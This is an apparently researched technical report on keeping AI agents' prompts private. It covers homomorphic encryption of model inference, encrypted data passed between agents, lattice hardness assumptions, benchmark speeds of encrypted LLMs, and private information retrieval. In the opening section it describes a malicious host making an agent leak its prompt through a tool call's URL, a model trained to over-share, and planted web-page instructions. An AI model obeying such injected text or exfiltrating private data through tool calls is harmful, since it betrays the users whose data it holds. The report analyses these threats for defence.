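With homomorphic encryption, a malicious host can run any program on the ciphertexts. The result looks the same to the host whatever the program did, so the prompt remains private if the client asks a single question and the answer stays on the client's device. The prompt may not remain private with an agent, because the host could run a program that outputs a tool call to open a page on the host's own website, with the prompt copied into the web address. The client would decrypt this output and open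 the page, and the host could then read the prompt in the website's log without breaking the encryption.

A proof that the host ran the agreed model would prevent this trick. It wouldn't stop the agreed model from putting too much private information into its tool calls, whether because its designer trained it to (a central worry of Green's) or because a web page contained planted instructions.

### Why the guarantee ends at the tool call

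Even with an honest host, an agent does things that encryption of the model calls can't cover. A run can be written as a loop. Let h₀ be the opening prompt, including any stored notes. At step t:

1. The client encrypts the history hₜ₋₁ and sends it to the host.
2. The host runs the model on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted output.
3. The client decrypts the output. If it is a tool call aₜ, the client sends aₜ to whoever provides the tool.
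4. The provider returns a result oₜ. The client adds the output and the result to the history, which becomes hₜ.

The proof applies to the first two steps. A simulator can forge everything the host sees across the whole run from the number of calls and their lengths. But an ordinary search engine has to read aₜ to answer it, so no simulator could forge the search engine's record without being given aₜ. The strongest provable guarantee for the run is that the host and the tool providers together learn nothing beyond L and the actions a₁, a₂ and so on. The model computed those actions from the private history, and the theorem does not limit how much of that history they reveal.

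In some simple cases, one can calculate how much an action reveals. Suppose the woman in the clinic example could have any of 1,024 conditions, all equally likely. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, identifying hers takes 10 bits of information. An action that leaves k conditions possible reveals log₂(1,024/k) bits. The table uses invented numbers to show what one search company might learn.

| What the search company has received | Candidates left | Bits revealed in all |
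|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 | 0 |
| A search for a psychiatrist in Leeds who takes new patients | 32 | 5 |
| That search, then one for clinics that monitor lithium | 4 | 8 |
| The search from the original example, which names bipolar disorder | 1 | 10 |

Encrypting the model calls does not change these figures. If one company runs both the model and the search engine, the company still learns the condition from the search, even though encryption hides it from the department that runs the model.

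Bits are a crude measure of harm. If all four remaining conditions would worry her employer equally, the last two bits hardly matter. The number of candidates also depends on what else the reader knows. The drug database's operator sees "lithium" and the search company sees "psychiatrist", but a data broker who buys both logs is left with fewer candidates than either of them.

One way to limit what searches reveal is to make the agent choose each one from a fixed menu. With a menu of eight, one search reveals at most 3 bits, and two reveal at most 6. But a free-text search can contain the entire prompt, and agents are useful mostly because they can write free text.

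Private information retrieval can hide some lookups from the database's owner, but it can't help with every action, since a psychiatrist's receptionist must read a patient's name to book her an appointment.

### Who carries out the tool calls

In the clinic example, the agent operator's server receives the model's output and carries out the tool calls. With encrypted inference, it can no longer carry them out. If a server without the key could tell from the ciphertexts whether the model's output requested a search for a psychiatrist or a plumber, it could distinguish a prompt that leads to the first search from an equally long prompt that leads to the second. That would contradict the simulation definition. A server that can carry out the right tool call must therefore be able to learn something about the prompt.

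Someone with the key therefore has to decrypt each output and act on it, and if no company is to read the prompts, that has to be the client. The software that runs the loop moves to the woman's own device, along with her stored notes and her password for the staff portal. Agents like Codex already carry out tool calls outside the model host, so they would need fewer changes than a hosted assistant that works overnight while her laptop is closed. The operator could keep a copy of the key on its own server, but then it could read everything again. It could also put the key in a TEE, in which case the privacy of the prompts would depend on the hardware as well as the encryption.

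### Encrypting what agents pass to each other

Cryptography can still protect data on its way from one agent to another. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues at J.P. Morgan AI Research, 2025) puts fixed software around the agents that encrypts data regardless of how the model behaves. Each database cell has a policy specifying who may read it, and the software encrypts the cell so that only those people can decrypt it. If a credit score passes through three intermediate agents, they relay it as ciphertext.

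In one scenario, an agent is supposed to send a manager, Alice, the salary of her employee Aron, but fetches the record of a different employee, Aaron. Alice gets a ciphertext that only Aaron's manager can open, so she doesn't get the answer, but the mistake doesn't expose Aaron's salary.

An answer can leak private data even when the reader may see every possible answer. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's if he doesn't. Because she can look up both salaries, the answer can reveal whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. AgentCrypt prevents this by letting people read a result only if they may read all the data used to compute it. This rule would also block harmless averages, so approved tools can attach looser policies to particular calculations.

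The security proof is again a simulation proof. It assumes a semi-malicious agent, which here means that an attacker may control everything the model writes but can't bypass the encryption software. What the attacker sees must be indistinguishable from an ideal run in which it can access only authorised data. In tests on 914 scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% and privacy held in all of them. The proof already implies the privacy result if the software works as designed, so the tests mainly show that the agents still get most of their work done.

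The guarantee covers only data that somebody has labelled with a policy. In the clinic example, a diagnosis that the model infers from a drug name and then types into a search box has no label unless the system tracks where the inference came from. Even with a label, the search company would have to be an authorised reader for the search to work. In its standard form, AgentCrypt also lets the agent that does a calculation see the raw data, and homomorphic encryption is optional.

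### The mathematical assumptions

Homomorphic encryption always needs an assumption about what computers can do, whereas the simple example of sharing between servers that don't collude needed none. Anyone could break the toy scheme by trying all 1,000 keys. In a real scheme, the key is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each ciphertext gives an attacker one equation about them. The attacker could solve these equations with school algebra if they contained no noise, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve them with noise. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors (LWE). If it is hard, ciphertexts look like random numbers, so the simulator can output random numbers.

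Nobody has proved that LWE is hard, but researchers have proved that breaking random instances of it would also solve the hardest cases of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management*, a 2026 paper on cloud encryption, describes the rest of the evidence that LWE is hard as decades of failed attempts to find a good attack.

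CKKS uses Ring-LWE, a more efficient variant that replaces each n × n block of numbers with one polynomial with n coefficients, where n is the degree of the ring. *A Post-Quantum Secure Lattice-Based Forward-Secure Identity Based Encryption* (2026) states the corresponding theorem that if no efficient quantum algorithm can find approximately shortest vectors in ideal lattices, which have the same extra structure as Ring-LWE, then no efficient quantum algorithm can distinguish Ring-LWE samples from random ones. A third variant, Module-LWE, uses short lists of polynomials. It underlies ML-KEM, the encryption standard that the US agency NIST chose to resist quantum computers, but according to *Structured lattices and their applications to security* (2026), its original purpose was homomorphic encryption without bootstrapping. *Beyond LWE* (2026) cites a result that, for the rings in common use,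 Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are equally hard up to polynomial factors.

For bootstrapping, the client gives the server an encryption of the secret key under that same key. The usual proofs don't show that this is safe, so cryptographers make another assumption, called circular security, that it is.

Homomorphic encryption can be vulnerable to attacks that do not break post-quantum standards such as ML-KEM. In April 2024, Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that he claimed could solve LWE for some settings. Smart's *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* examined what this would mean for homomorphic encryption. According to a summary in *The Paper*, a thread on the forum of the OpenFHE software library, the settings of CKKS and two related schemes were closer to those under attack than the settings of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. CKKS needs a large modulus to make room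 for growing noise, and a large modulus makes LWE easier to attack. Chen then announced a bug in the algorithm that he could not fix, according to an update to *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* (2024). In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon posted a draft with another quantum algorithm that might have threatened LWE. The blogger fprox, in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, listed homomorphic encryption among the schemes that might be broken, but later added "update: No!" to the headline.

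### The findings of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices that affects some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, gives the running time as n^O(log n) when the number of polynomials in each list is fixed. This is 2 raised to an exponent that grows like (log₂ n)², whereas earlier attacks had exponents roughly proportional to n. Raising n from 256 to 65,536 makes it 256 times larger but makes (log₂ n)² only four times larger, so increasing the degree n adds much less security against this attack than people had thought.

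No one can use the attack today. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the attack needs extremely large degrees, while NIST's schemes use degrees of 256 to 1,024. Homomorphic encryption comes somewhat closer to the sizes the attack needs, since CKKS with bootstrapping commonly uses degrees of 32,768 or 65,536. This doesn't show that the attack is practical there, because the formula omits constants that could make an enormous difference, and CIRG published no estimate for homomorphic encryption.

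Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, though CIRG mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) stresses that Anthropic's result doesn't weaken unstructured lattices. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, but CIRG reaches the same conclusion. A homomorphic scheme based on plain LWE would avoid the structure that the attack exploits, but it would be considerably slower.

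In a second disclosure, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but they said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

Whether they affect homomorphic encryption has not been disclosed. They probably don't, because ML-KEM rests on Module-LWE and a general attack on LWE would presumably have affected it too. The companies also urge a faster move to the post-quantum standards because those rely on different mathematics, which suggests the problem lies in older public-key systems. But Chen's algorithm, had it worked, would have threatened CKKS before ML-KEM, so homomorphic encryption isn't necessarily safe just because the standards are.

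If the problem does lie in the older systems, an agent's tool calls are more exposed than its encrypted prompts. The prompts remain encrypted even if an eavesdropper breaks the TLS connection to the model host. Searches sent to the search engine are protected only by TLS, so an eavesdropper who breaks that connection can read them.

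## Prototype tests: running language models on encrypted data

The proofs limit what a server can learn from an encrypted prompt, but not how long it takes to answer. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), which compares eight ways to protect prompts, puts homomorphic encryption at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference for full language models. Seven months later, on 30 November 2026, the company Belfort opened an encrypted chatbot called Bel-0 to the public. It generates about two tokens per second, according to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026).

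The older estimate that encryption makes a model 10,000 times slower is out of date for a single user. If it held for Bel-0, the same model without encryption would have to write 20,000 tokens per second for one person, and it is far slower than that. The gap in cost may still be that large, because an ordinary server shares its GPUs (the chips that run the models) among many users, while Bel-0 serves one at a time.

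The first encrypted neural networks were very small, such as CryptoNets, which recognised handwritten digits in 2016. Iron and BOLT later handled transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, by having the client and server exchange messages throughout the computation. Many later tests used BERT, a small transformer that reads text but doesn't write it. THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT on 128 tokens with one A100 GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran THOR's algorithm on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds, about 24 times faster through better software alone.

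### Multiplying by large matrices

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer multiplies the list by several large matrices of weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens (a step called attention) and applies a few nonlinear functions.

The server has the unencrypted weights, so most of these products combine an encrypted number with a plain one, which takes relatively little compute. But CKKS works on a whole packed list at once, position by position, while a matrix product combines numbers from different positions, so the server has to rotate the list to line them up. For example, if the encrypted list is (3, 4) and the matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (5, 6), the answer should be (11, 39), because 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 and 5 × 3 + 6 ×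 4 = 39.

1. The server multiplies (3, 4) by the matrix's main diagonal, (1, 6), and gets (3, 24).
2. It rotates the list to (4, 3), multiplies by the other diagonal, (2, 5), and gets (8, 15).
3. It adds the two results and gets (11, 39).

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 4,096 such diagonals, and rotations are among the slowest operations in CKKS. Much of the research therefore concerns packing, the arrangement of numbers inside ciphertexts. With the settings common for language models, a ciphertext has room for 32,768 numbers, so one token's list fills only an eighth of it. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, fill the rest with interleaved copies of the list, which lets the server handle several diagonals at once. In their toy example with eight places and a list of four numbers, this cuts the rotations from six to three.

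Before the server can do the encrypted multiplication, it has to convert the weights into a format that matches the ciphertexts, and this conversion can also be slow. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, adapted THOR's packing to Llama and found that the conversion took 30 of the 41 seconds needed to multiply by one layer's weights. Their system, Themis, reuses each converted diagonal for several ciphertexts, which cuts the conversion to about one second and the whole multiplication step to about five.

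### Replacing softmax and other nonlinear functions

The server also has to replace functions other than softmax with polynomials. SiLU, which Llama uses where BERT uses the similar function GELU, also contains an exponential and a division. Layer normalisation, which keeps numbers at a steady size, needs an inverse square root.

The designer chooses an interval that should contain every input, sets a maximum error τ and looks for the polynomial of lowest degree that stays within the error. Fan and colleagues give a standard bound for a degree that is high enough:

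d ≥ h(C/τ)^(1/s)

Here h is half the width of the interval, while C and s depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the width of the interval doubles the degree the bound requires. A few unusually large values can therefore slow the computation for all the others. Themis uses two remedies from earlier work. A fixed public prefix absorbs extreme values that otherwise arise at the start of a text, and a change of coordinates spreads large values over many positions.

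For softmax, the server starts with scores small enough for a simple polynomial to approximate the exponential. It then squares the results and rescales them to add up to one, which has the same effect as doubling the scores. Most layers of Themis repeat the squaring and rescaling twice, and the last layer does it five times.

The approximations reduced accuracy only slightly in the tests so far. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 12.67 to 12.79 when Fan and colleagues replaced Llama's functions with polynomials. They measured this on only 1,016 tokens and without encryption. They reported no perplexity for the encrypted model, though three encrypted runs on one 128-token prompt all produced the expected next token. In TurboFHE's run of Llama, the model's final internal values were off by about 0.035%. Neither test shows whether errors build up over thousands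 of generated tokens.

The intervals come from sample texts, so an unusual prompt may produce a value outside its interval, where the polynomial can be wildly wrong. Fan and colleagues add safety margins but acknowledge that calibration can't guarantee that every input will stay inside. If one doesn't, the server can't detect the error because it can't read the value.

Evaluating the polynomials takes little time. One layer of Themis takes 11.1 seconds for 128 tokens. The feed-forward part, which contains the largest matrices, accounts for 4.3 seconds of that, while SiLU takes less than half a second in every configuration. Bootstrapping takes 2.3 seconds, and the nonlinear functions add to that time because each multiplication inside a polynomial uses up a level.

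### Choosing a token and storing the earlier ones

At the end of each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, 128,256 of them for Llama-3-8B. Picking the highest score requires comparisons, and CKKS has to approximate those too. *MOAI* (2026) reports that this selection takes 2.5 seconds. The client can instead decrypt the scores and choose the token, but this requires a message in each direction for every token.

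Chatbots often pick each token at random, weighted by its probability. A standard method is to add up the token probabilities until the total passes a random number, then pick the token at that point. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) adapts this method to CKKS. A small numerical error can move the stopping point to a neighbouring token, so the order of the vocabulary affects how much damage the error does.

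Each new token also depends on all the earlier ones. An ordinary server stores two lists of numbers for each past token, its key and its value, in a KV cache, so it processes only the newest token at each step. Earlier encrypted systems packed their data for texts of fixed length. According to *CryptoGen* (2026), adding one token didn't fit this layout, so these systems had to process all the earlier tokens again. With an encrypted cache, the work per step grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

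Cachemir packs the keys of many tokens into one ciphertext and spreads each value list over several ciphertexts, so the server can append new tokens with little computation. Yu and colleagues found that this made generation 11 to 133 times faster than THOR's method without a cache.

### Measured speeds

All the GPUs in the table are made by Nvidia. Reading means processing a prompt in one go, after which the model can produce its first token. Generating means producing one more token.

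| System | Task | Hardware | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s | Fan and colleagues |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85 s | You and colleagues |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 22 s | You and colleagues |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B generates a token | One A100 | Under 100 s | Yu and colleagues |
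| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B generates a token | Eight B200s | About 0.6 s | Belfort |

The Cachemir figure is an estimate, calculated by adding the times of separate modules. MOAI is even slower. Its times for a single token add up to 24 seconds per layer, or about 13 minutes over 32 layers, and the feed-forward matrices account for three-quarters of that.

TurboFHE ran only about four times faster on eight GPUs than on one, partly because the GPUs spend time exchanging data and partly because some bootstraps must wait for the results of others.

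### Sharing the computation between several parties

With secure multi-party computation, the parties can compute nonlinear functions by exchanging messages, without bootstrapping. *From Models to Services* (2026) credits the PUMA system with the first test on a model of seven billion parameters. PUMA took about five minutes to generate each token and relied on all three parties following the protocol.

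The network is usually the bottleneck. *FuseFSS* (2026) splits inference between two servers, and each inference needs new key material prepared in advance. Even the slower connection in its projections carries 400 megabytes per second with a delay of four milliseconds. Two data centres might have such a link, but a phone and a data centre wouldn't.

*Maverick* (2026) reports that a laptop using its protocol got 7 to 15 tokens per second from Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters, in a mode that lets the client verify the server's work but doesn't hide the prompt from the server. With privacy switched on, Maverick was 10 to 12 times faster than a rival system called MOSAIC, but this was in a data centre and with random masks computed beforehand. The paper leaves reducing the number of message exchanges to future work.

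### Belfort's encrypted chatbot

Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B under homomorphic encryption and starts answering within five seconds. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives its speed as 1.7 tokens per second, which De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, rounds up to two. Either speed is more than a hundred times Cachemir's, though Bel-0 runs on much more powerful hardware.

On the chatbot's front page, *Encrypted chat*, Belfort invites questions "you'd never tell the cloud" but warns users not to submit real sensitive data. The warning is warranted because everyone who uses the preview shares one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext, including Belfort, can therefore decrypt it. The preview shows that the computation works, but its encryption doesn't yet keep anything secret.

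Testers have already run the system with their own keys, so the shared key is a choice made for the preview rather than a flaw in the method. With individual keys, each user would have to upload about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys once, which takes an hour at 100 megabits per second, and the server would have to store a separate set for every user. By comparison, a prompt with a 100-token answer uses about 1.4 megabytes of traffic.

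Even with individual keys, the server would still see the time, size and network address of each request, and Bel-0 gives no proof that the server ran the right model. Belfort correctly replies that conventional AI services offer no such proof either, but this comparison understates the risk when an agent uses Bel-0, because a dishonest host could run a different model that leaks the prompt through a tool call.

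The preview is too limited to run much of an agent. A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and a typical agent's standing instructions and tool list would exceed that on their own. The prompt and answer together can have at most 513 tokens, and Bel-0 keeps no history between requests.

### An agent run of 20,000 tokens

Suppose an agent generates 20,000 tokens while planning, calling tools and writing its answer. Multiplying by the measured times gives:

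| System | Time per token | Time for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PUMA | About 5 minutes | 69 days |
| Cachemir | Under 100 seconds | Up to 23 days |
| Bel-0 | 0.59 seconds | 3.3 hours |

Three hours would be tolerable for a job that runs overnight, but much too slow for the woman in the clinic example, who wants to know whether she can take her ibuprofen. The run would also take about 26 GPU-hours on eight B200s. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, which would bring the price of the run to about $7.

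The 3.3-hour estimate is optimistic because Belfort measured the speed within the 513-token limit. In a longer run, the encrypted cache takes up more GPU memory and increases the computation needed for every token. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to read input. If Bel-0 could read a 5,000-token web page in pieces of 128 tokens, at five seconds each, the page would take a little over three minutes. At TurboFHE's speed on eight GPUs, it would take 14 minutes.

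Reading input takes up most of the time if the server discards its cache between model calls. In a hypothetical run, the opening prompt is 2,000 tokens and the agent makes 100 model calls, each 500 tokens longer than the last. If the server keeps its cache, it processes about 51,500 tokens, which takes 34 minutes at Bel-0's reading speed. If it discards the cache and the agent resends everything each time, as Codex does, the server processes about 2.7 million tokens, which takes 29 hours. An encrypted cache would be safer to keep than an ordinary one, since the host couldn't read it.

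Some of the text doesn't need encryption. Fan and colleagues describe a system that took 85 seconds to read 4,096 tokens with Llama-2-7B on eight GPUs, because only the last 128 tokens were private. An agent could leave its standing instructions unencrypted, as they are the same for every user and come before anything private. A psychiatrist's web page is public too, but the agent reads it after the woman's message, so the model's internal values for the page depend on what she wrote. The agent would also have to tell the host which page it was, which would be enough to reveal what her query was about.

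Model quality is another obstacle. Belfort acknowledges that Llama 3.1 8B falls far short of the best current models. Anyone with a good laptop can also run a model of that size without showing the prompt to a model host, so encryption would be more useful for models that are too large to run at home or whose owners don't release them. Belfort plans versions with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

### Cheaper ways to disguise a prompt

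Some designers accept weaker protection in exchange for speed. PermLLM, from 2024, uses secret sharing for most of the computation but lets one party compute the nonlinear functions on readable but shuffled numbers. The shuffling was supposed to make the numbers useless to that party. PermLLM reported about three seconds per token for a six-billion-parameter model, far faster than PUMA.

In 2025, Thomas and colleagues, in *Hidden No More*, recovered prompts almost perfectly from shuffled internal values, with an attack that worked against PermLLM and two similar schemes. In general terms, shuffling hides the order of the numbers but leaves the numbers themselves, which depend closely on the text. An attacker with a copy of the model can use that connection to work back to the prompt. No simulation proof covered the shuffled values, so the schemes' security had depended on nobody finding such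 a method.

In split inference, the user's device runs the first few layers and sends the resulting numbers, rather than the words, to a remote host. *LLM-Redactor* notes that attackers can sometimes recover the input from these numbers. It also describes a scheme that secret-shares only the first step, in which the model looks up each token's list of numbers. No single server sees the tokens at that step, but all the later layers run on readable values.

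*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) presents Talaria, a system that combines disguised numbers with protected hardware. Talaria runs the large matrix multiplications on an ordinary GPU and the more revealing steps inside a protected virtual machine, which also converts the GPU's results back into usable form. The user therefore has to trust both the hardware and the disguise.

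The simplest method is to change some of the words. *LLM-Redactor* replaces each eligible word with a similar one with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), where a smaller ε means more privacy. At the default ε = 4, the probability is about 1.8%, so an eligible word such as "lithium" reaches the host unchanged about 98% of the time. At ε = 1, the probability rises to 27%, and the agent might well look up the wrong drug.

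## Private retrieval: fetching a record without revealing which one

Encrypted inference hides a prompt from the model host, but it doesn't protect the lookups that follow. In the clinic example, the drug-interaction database still receives the names of both drugs. Private information retrieval (PIR) would let the database server return the right record without learning which one it was.

### The definition and the trivial solution

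In 1995, Chor, Goldreich and colleagues defined the problem in *Private Information Retrieval*. The database is a string of n bits, one or more servers hold copies of it, and the client wants the bit at position i. A scheme must be correct, so the client always ends up with the right bit. It must also be private. For any two positions i and j, and any query q that a server might receive,

Pr[server receives q | client wants i] = Pr[server receives q | client wants j]

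The query therefore tells the server nothing about the position, even if the server has unlimited computing power.

The trivial solution is for the client to download the entire n-bit database and look up the bit locally, so that its request is the same whichever bit it wants. Chor and colleagues prove that with a single server and this strict kind of privacy, no scheme can use less traffic. Suppose two different databases could lead to the same exchange of messages. They must differ in some bit j. Because the scheme is private, a client who wants bit j could have had that same exchange, and it would compute the same answer for both databases and be wrong about one of them. Each of the 2ⁿ possible databases therefore needs its own exchange, and distinguishing 2ⁿ exchanges takes n bits.

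Downloading everything is sometimes the best choice. A yes-or-no table of interactions between 2,000 drugs has about two million entries and would fit in 250 kilobytes, so an agent could keep it on the woman's phone. A web search index is too large for this. *Private Web Search with Tiptoe* (Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a standard keyword index of 360 million pages would take up 4.6 tebibytes on the user's device.

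### Two servers that don't talk to each other

Chor and colleagues avoided the limit by using several servers that hold identical copies of the database. Suppose the database is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the client wants the third bit.

1. The client flips a coin for each position to choose a random set, say {1, 3, 4}, and sends it to server A.
2. It removes position 3 from the set (or adds it, if the coin had left it out) and sends the result, {1, 4}, to server B.
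3. Each server adds up the bits at the positions it received and returns 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Server A gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and returns 1. Server B gets 1 + 1 = 2 and returns 0.
4. The client combines the two answers in the same way. 1 + 0 = 1, which is the third bit.

Positions 1 and 4 are in both sets, so they cancel out. Each server is equally likely to receive any of the 16 possible sets, whichever bit the client wants.

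If the two servers compare their sets, they can see that the sets differ only at position 3, which reveals which record the client wanted. Chor and colleagues assume that this won't happen because a server caught colluding would be ruined, like a bank caught in fraud. They add that a user with more to lose than the server should choose a different scheme. The first argument seems weak for agents, because the client can't detect two servers comparing logs, and in Dragos's tests, companies passed prompts on without their customers' knowledge.

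For single bits, this scheme saves no traffic, since the client has to send n bits to each server to describe its sets. It does save traffic when records are longer. With a million records of one kilobyte each, the client sends 125 kilobytes to each server and gets one kilobyte back from each, for a total of 252 kilobytes instead of a gigabyte. Another two-server scheme in the same paper needs traffic that grows only with the cube root of n, which is about 12,300 bits for a database of about a billion bits.

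### One server and an encrypted query

The single-server limit applies only if privacy must hold against unlimited computing power. Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky showed in 1997 that one server is enough if privacy only has to hold against realistic computing power. Most recent schemes encrypt the query with lattice-based homomorphic encryption, so they depend on the same assumptions as encrypted inference.

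The toy encryption scheme from the discussion of proofs, with arithmetic modulo 1,000 and the secret key 7, shows how this works. The database now holds the digits 2, 5, 3 and 1, and the client wants the third digit. The client encrypts a 1 for that record and a 0 for each of the others.

| Record | Client encrypts | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | (412, 885) |
| 5 | 0 | (95, 667) |
| 3 | 1 | (230, 711) |
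| 1 | 0 | (618, 329) |

The server multiplies each ciphertext by the matching record and adds the results to get (607, 567). The client computes 567 − 607 × 7 = −3,682, which is 318 modulo 1,000. Rounding to the nearest hundred removes the noise and leaves 3, the third record.

The server can't distinguish the encrypted 1 from the encrypted 0s, so it has to include every record in its computation. Safely skipping record 2 would require knowing that the client didn't want it. Beimel, Ishai and Malkin (2004) showed that servers can't avoid this work when they store only the database itself. A PIR server therefore has to scan all of a one-gigabyte database to return a few kilobytes, unless someone has done some of the work beforehand.

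Sending a ciphertext for every record would also make the query very long. Many schemes shorten it by arranging the records in a square. With a million records in a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, the client sends 1,000 ciphertexts to select a column, and the server returns that column encrypted. *GPIR*, a 2026 system that runs PIR on graphics chips, uses another type of scheme, whose traffic grows only with the logarithm of the number of records.

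### What preprocessing costs

In the toy example, the first number of the answer, 607, depends on the records and the client's random numbers but not on which record the client wants. If all clients use the same public random numbers, with a new secret key for each query, the server can compute this part of the answer in advance. In the SimplePIR scheme, the server does this and sends the result, called a hint, to each client once. In later "hintless" schemes, the server keeps the hint, and the client sends an extra key that lets the server compress its answer.

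*High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (Kim, 2026) compares several schemes on a one-gigabyte database of 32-kilobyte records. AltoPIR is Kim's own system.

| Scheme | Server preparation | One-off download | Traffic per query | Time per query on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePIR | 499 s | 211 MB | 275 KB | 77 ms |
| YPIR+SP | 15 s | None | 806 KB | 384 ms |
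| ReinsPIRe | 101 s | None | 364 KB | 155 ms |
| AltoPIR | 13 s | None | 304 KB | 123 ms |

SimplePIR is the fastest per query, but an agent must first download a hint a fifth the size of the database, even if it needs only one record and will never use the database again. The hint also changes whenever a record does. AltoPIR's clients store nothing, so only the server has to update its prepared data. Kim recommends applying changes in groups because one change takes about as much work as many.

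AltoPIR still reads every record. Its main improvement is sharing each pass over the database among many clients' queries, using the matrix units in recent Intel processors. With 16 cores, it answers 2,013 queries per second on the one-gigabyte database, while ReinsPIRe, the fastest of the earlier hintless schemes in the test, answers 83.

A different kind of preprocessing lets the server skip most records. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) describes the server first sending the whole public database to the client, which uses it to set up a private state for later queries. The client doesn't need to keep the full copy. Query times for such schemes exclude the initial transfer and setup.

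An agent usually has a name, such as "lithium", rather than a record number. A standard solution uses public hash functions to give each name two possible positions. The client always fetches both, whether or not the name is in the database, so the number of requests reveals nothing to the server. Each lookup therefore takes two queries.

### Searching by meaning

A search for a nearby psychiatrist has no exact key to look up. Modern search systems convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. To compare a query with a document, they multiply the two lists position by position and add up the products. A higher total means a better match. The documents' lists are public, so a server can compute this total on an encrypted query using only the fast operations from the toy example.

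The search engine Tiptoe uses this method. Its servers first group documents on similar topics into clusters, and the client downloads each cluster's average embedding.

1. The client converts the query into an embedding on the user's own device and finds the closest cluster.
2. It prepares a long list with one block for each cluster. The block for the chosen cluster contains the query's embedding, and all the others contain zeros. It encrypts the whole list and sends it.
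3. The servers compute over every document, but the zeros cancel the other clusters, so the encrypted answer contains only the scores for the chosen one.
4. The client decrypts the scores and uses PIR to fetch the web addresses of the best matches.

Henzinger and colleagues ran Tiptoe on 45 servers with 360 million web pages. A search took 2.7 seconds, used 57 mebibytes of traffic and cost about $0.003 in computing. The delay is so short because almost three-quarters of the traffic is sent before the user types anything. The researchers estimate that searching eight billion documents would need about 13 times the computation and 140 mebibytes of traffic per search.

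Tiptoe's search results are noticeably worse than those of ordinary search. On a test set of 3.2 million documents, it puts the best result in position 7.7 "on average", while a leading non-private system puts it in position 2.3. These figures make Tiptoe look better than it is. It searches the cluster that contains the best document for only about 35% of queries. For the rest, that document doesn't appear in the results at all, so an ordinary average position can't be calculated. The 7.7 seems to be the inverse of the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, with 0 for a missing result. Tiptoe also does badly on exact strings such as phone numbers and uncommon names, so it would be better at finding pages about lithium than the page of a particular psychiatrist.

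### Apple's deployed lookups

Ordinary phones already use private information retrieval (PIR). In *Combining Machine Learning and Homomorphic Encryption in the Apple Ecosystem* (2024), Apple describes using it to fetch company logos for emails, identify callers and check whether a web address is on a list of adult sites. In 2025 Apple opened the method to other companies' web filters. According to text/plain's *First Look* (2025), the phone first checks each web address against a compact local list. It sends a PIR query only if it finds a possible match, and the query goes through a relay that hides the phone's network address from the filter's owner.

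Apple's photo app can search by meaning. The phone picks out a possible landmark in a photo, converts that part of the image into an embedding and sends the encrypted embedding to Apple's servers, which compare it with an index of known places. To save computation, the phone also sends the number of the index section to search. This number isn't encrypted and could reveal roughly what is in the photo, so the phone hides it among fake queries and sends everything through a third party's relay. As a result, Apple can't tell which queries are real or which come from the same phone.

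Apple states the strength of this protection using differential privacy, which limits what someone can infer from randomised data, and gives the values ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Very roughly, any pattern the server sees can be at most e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely with one photo library as with a slightly different one, with a tiny allowance for exceptions. This is weaker than PIR, where the factor is 1 or indistinguishable from 1.

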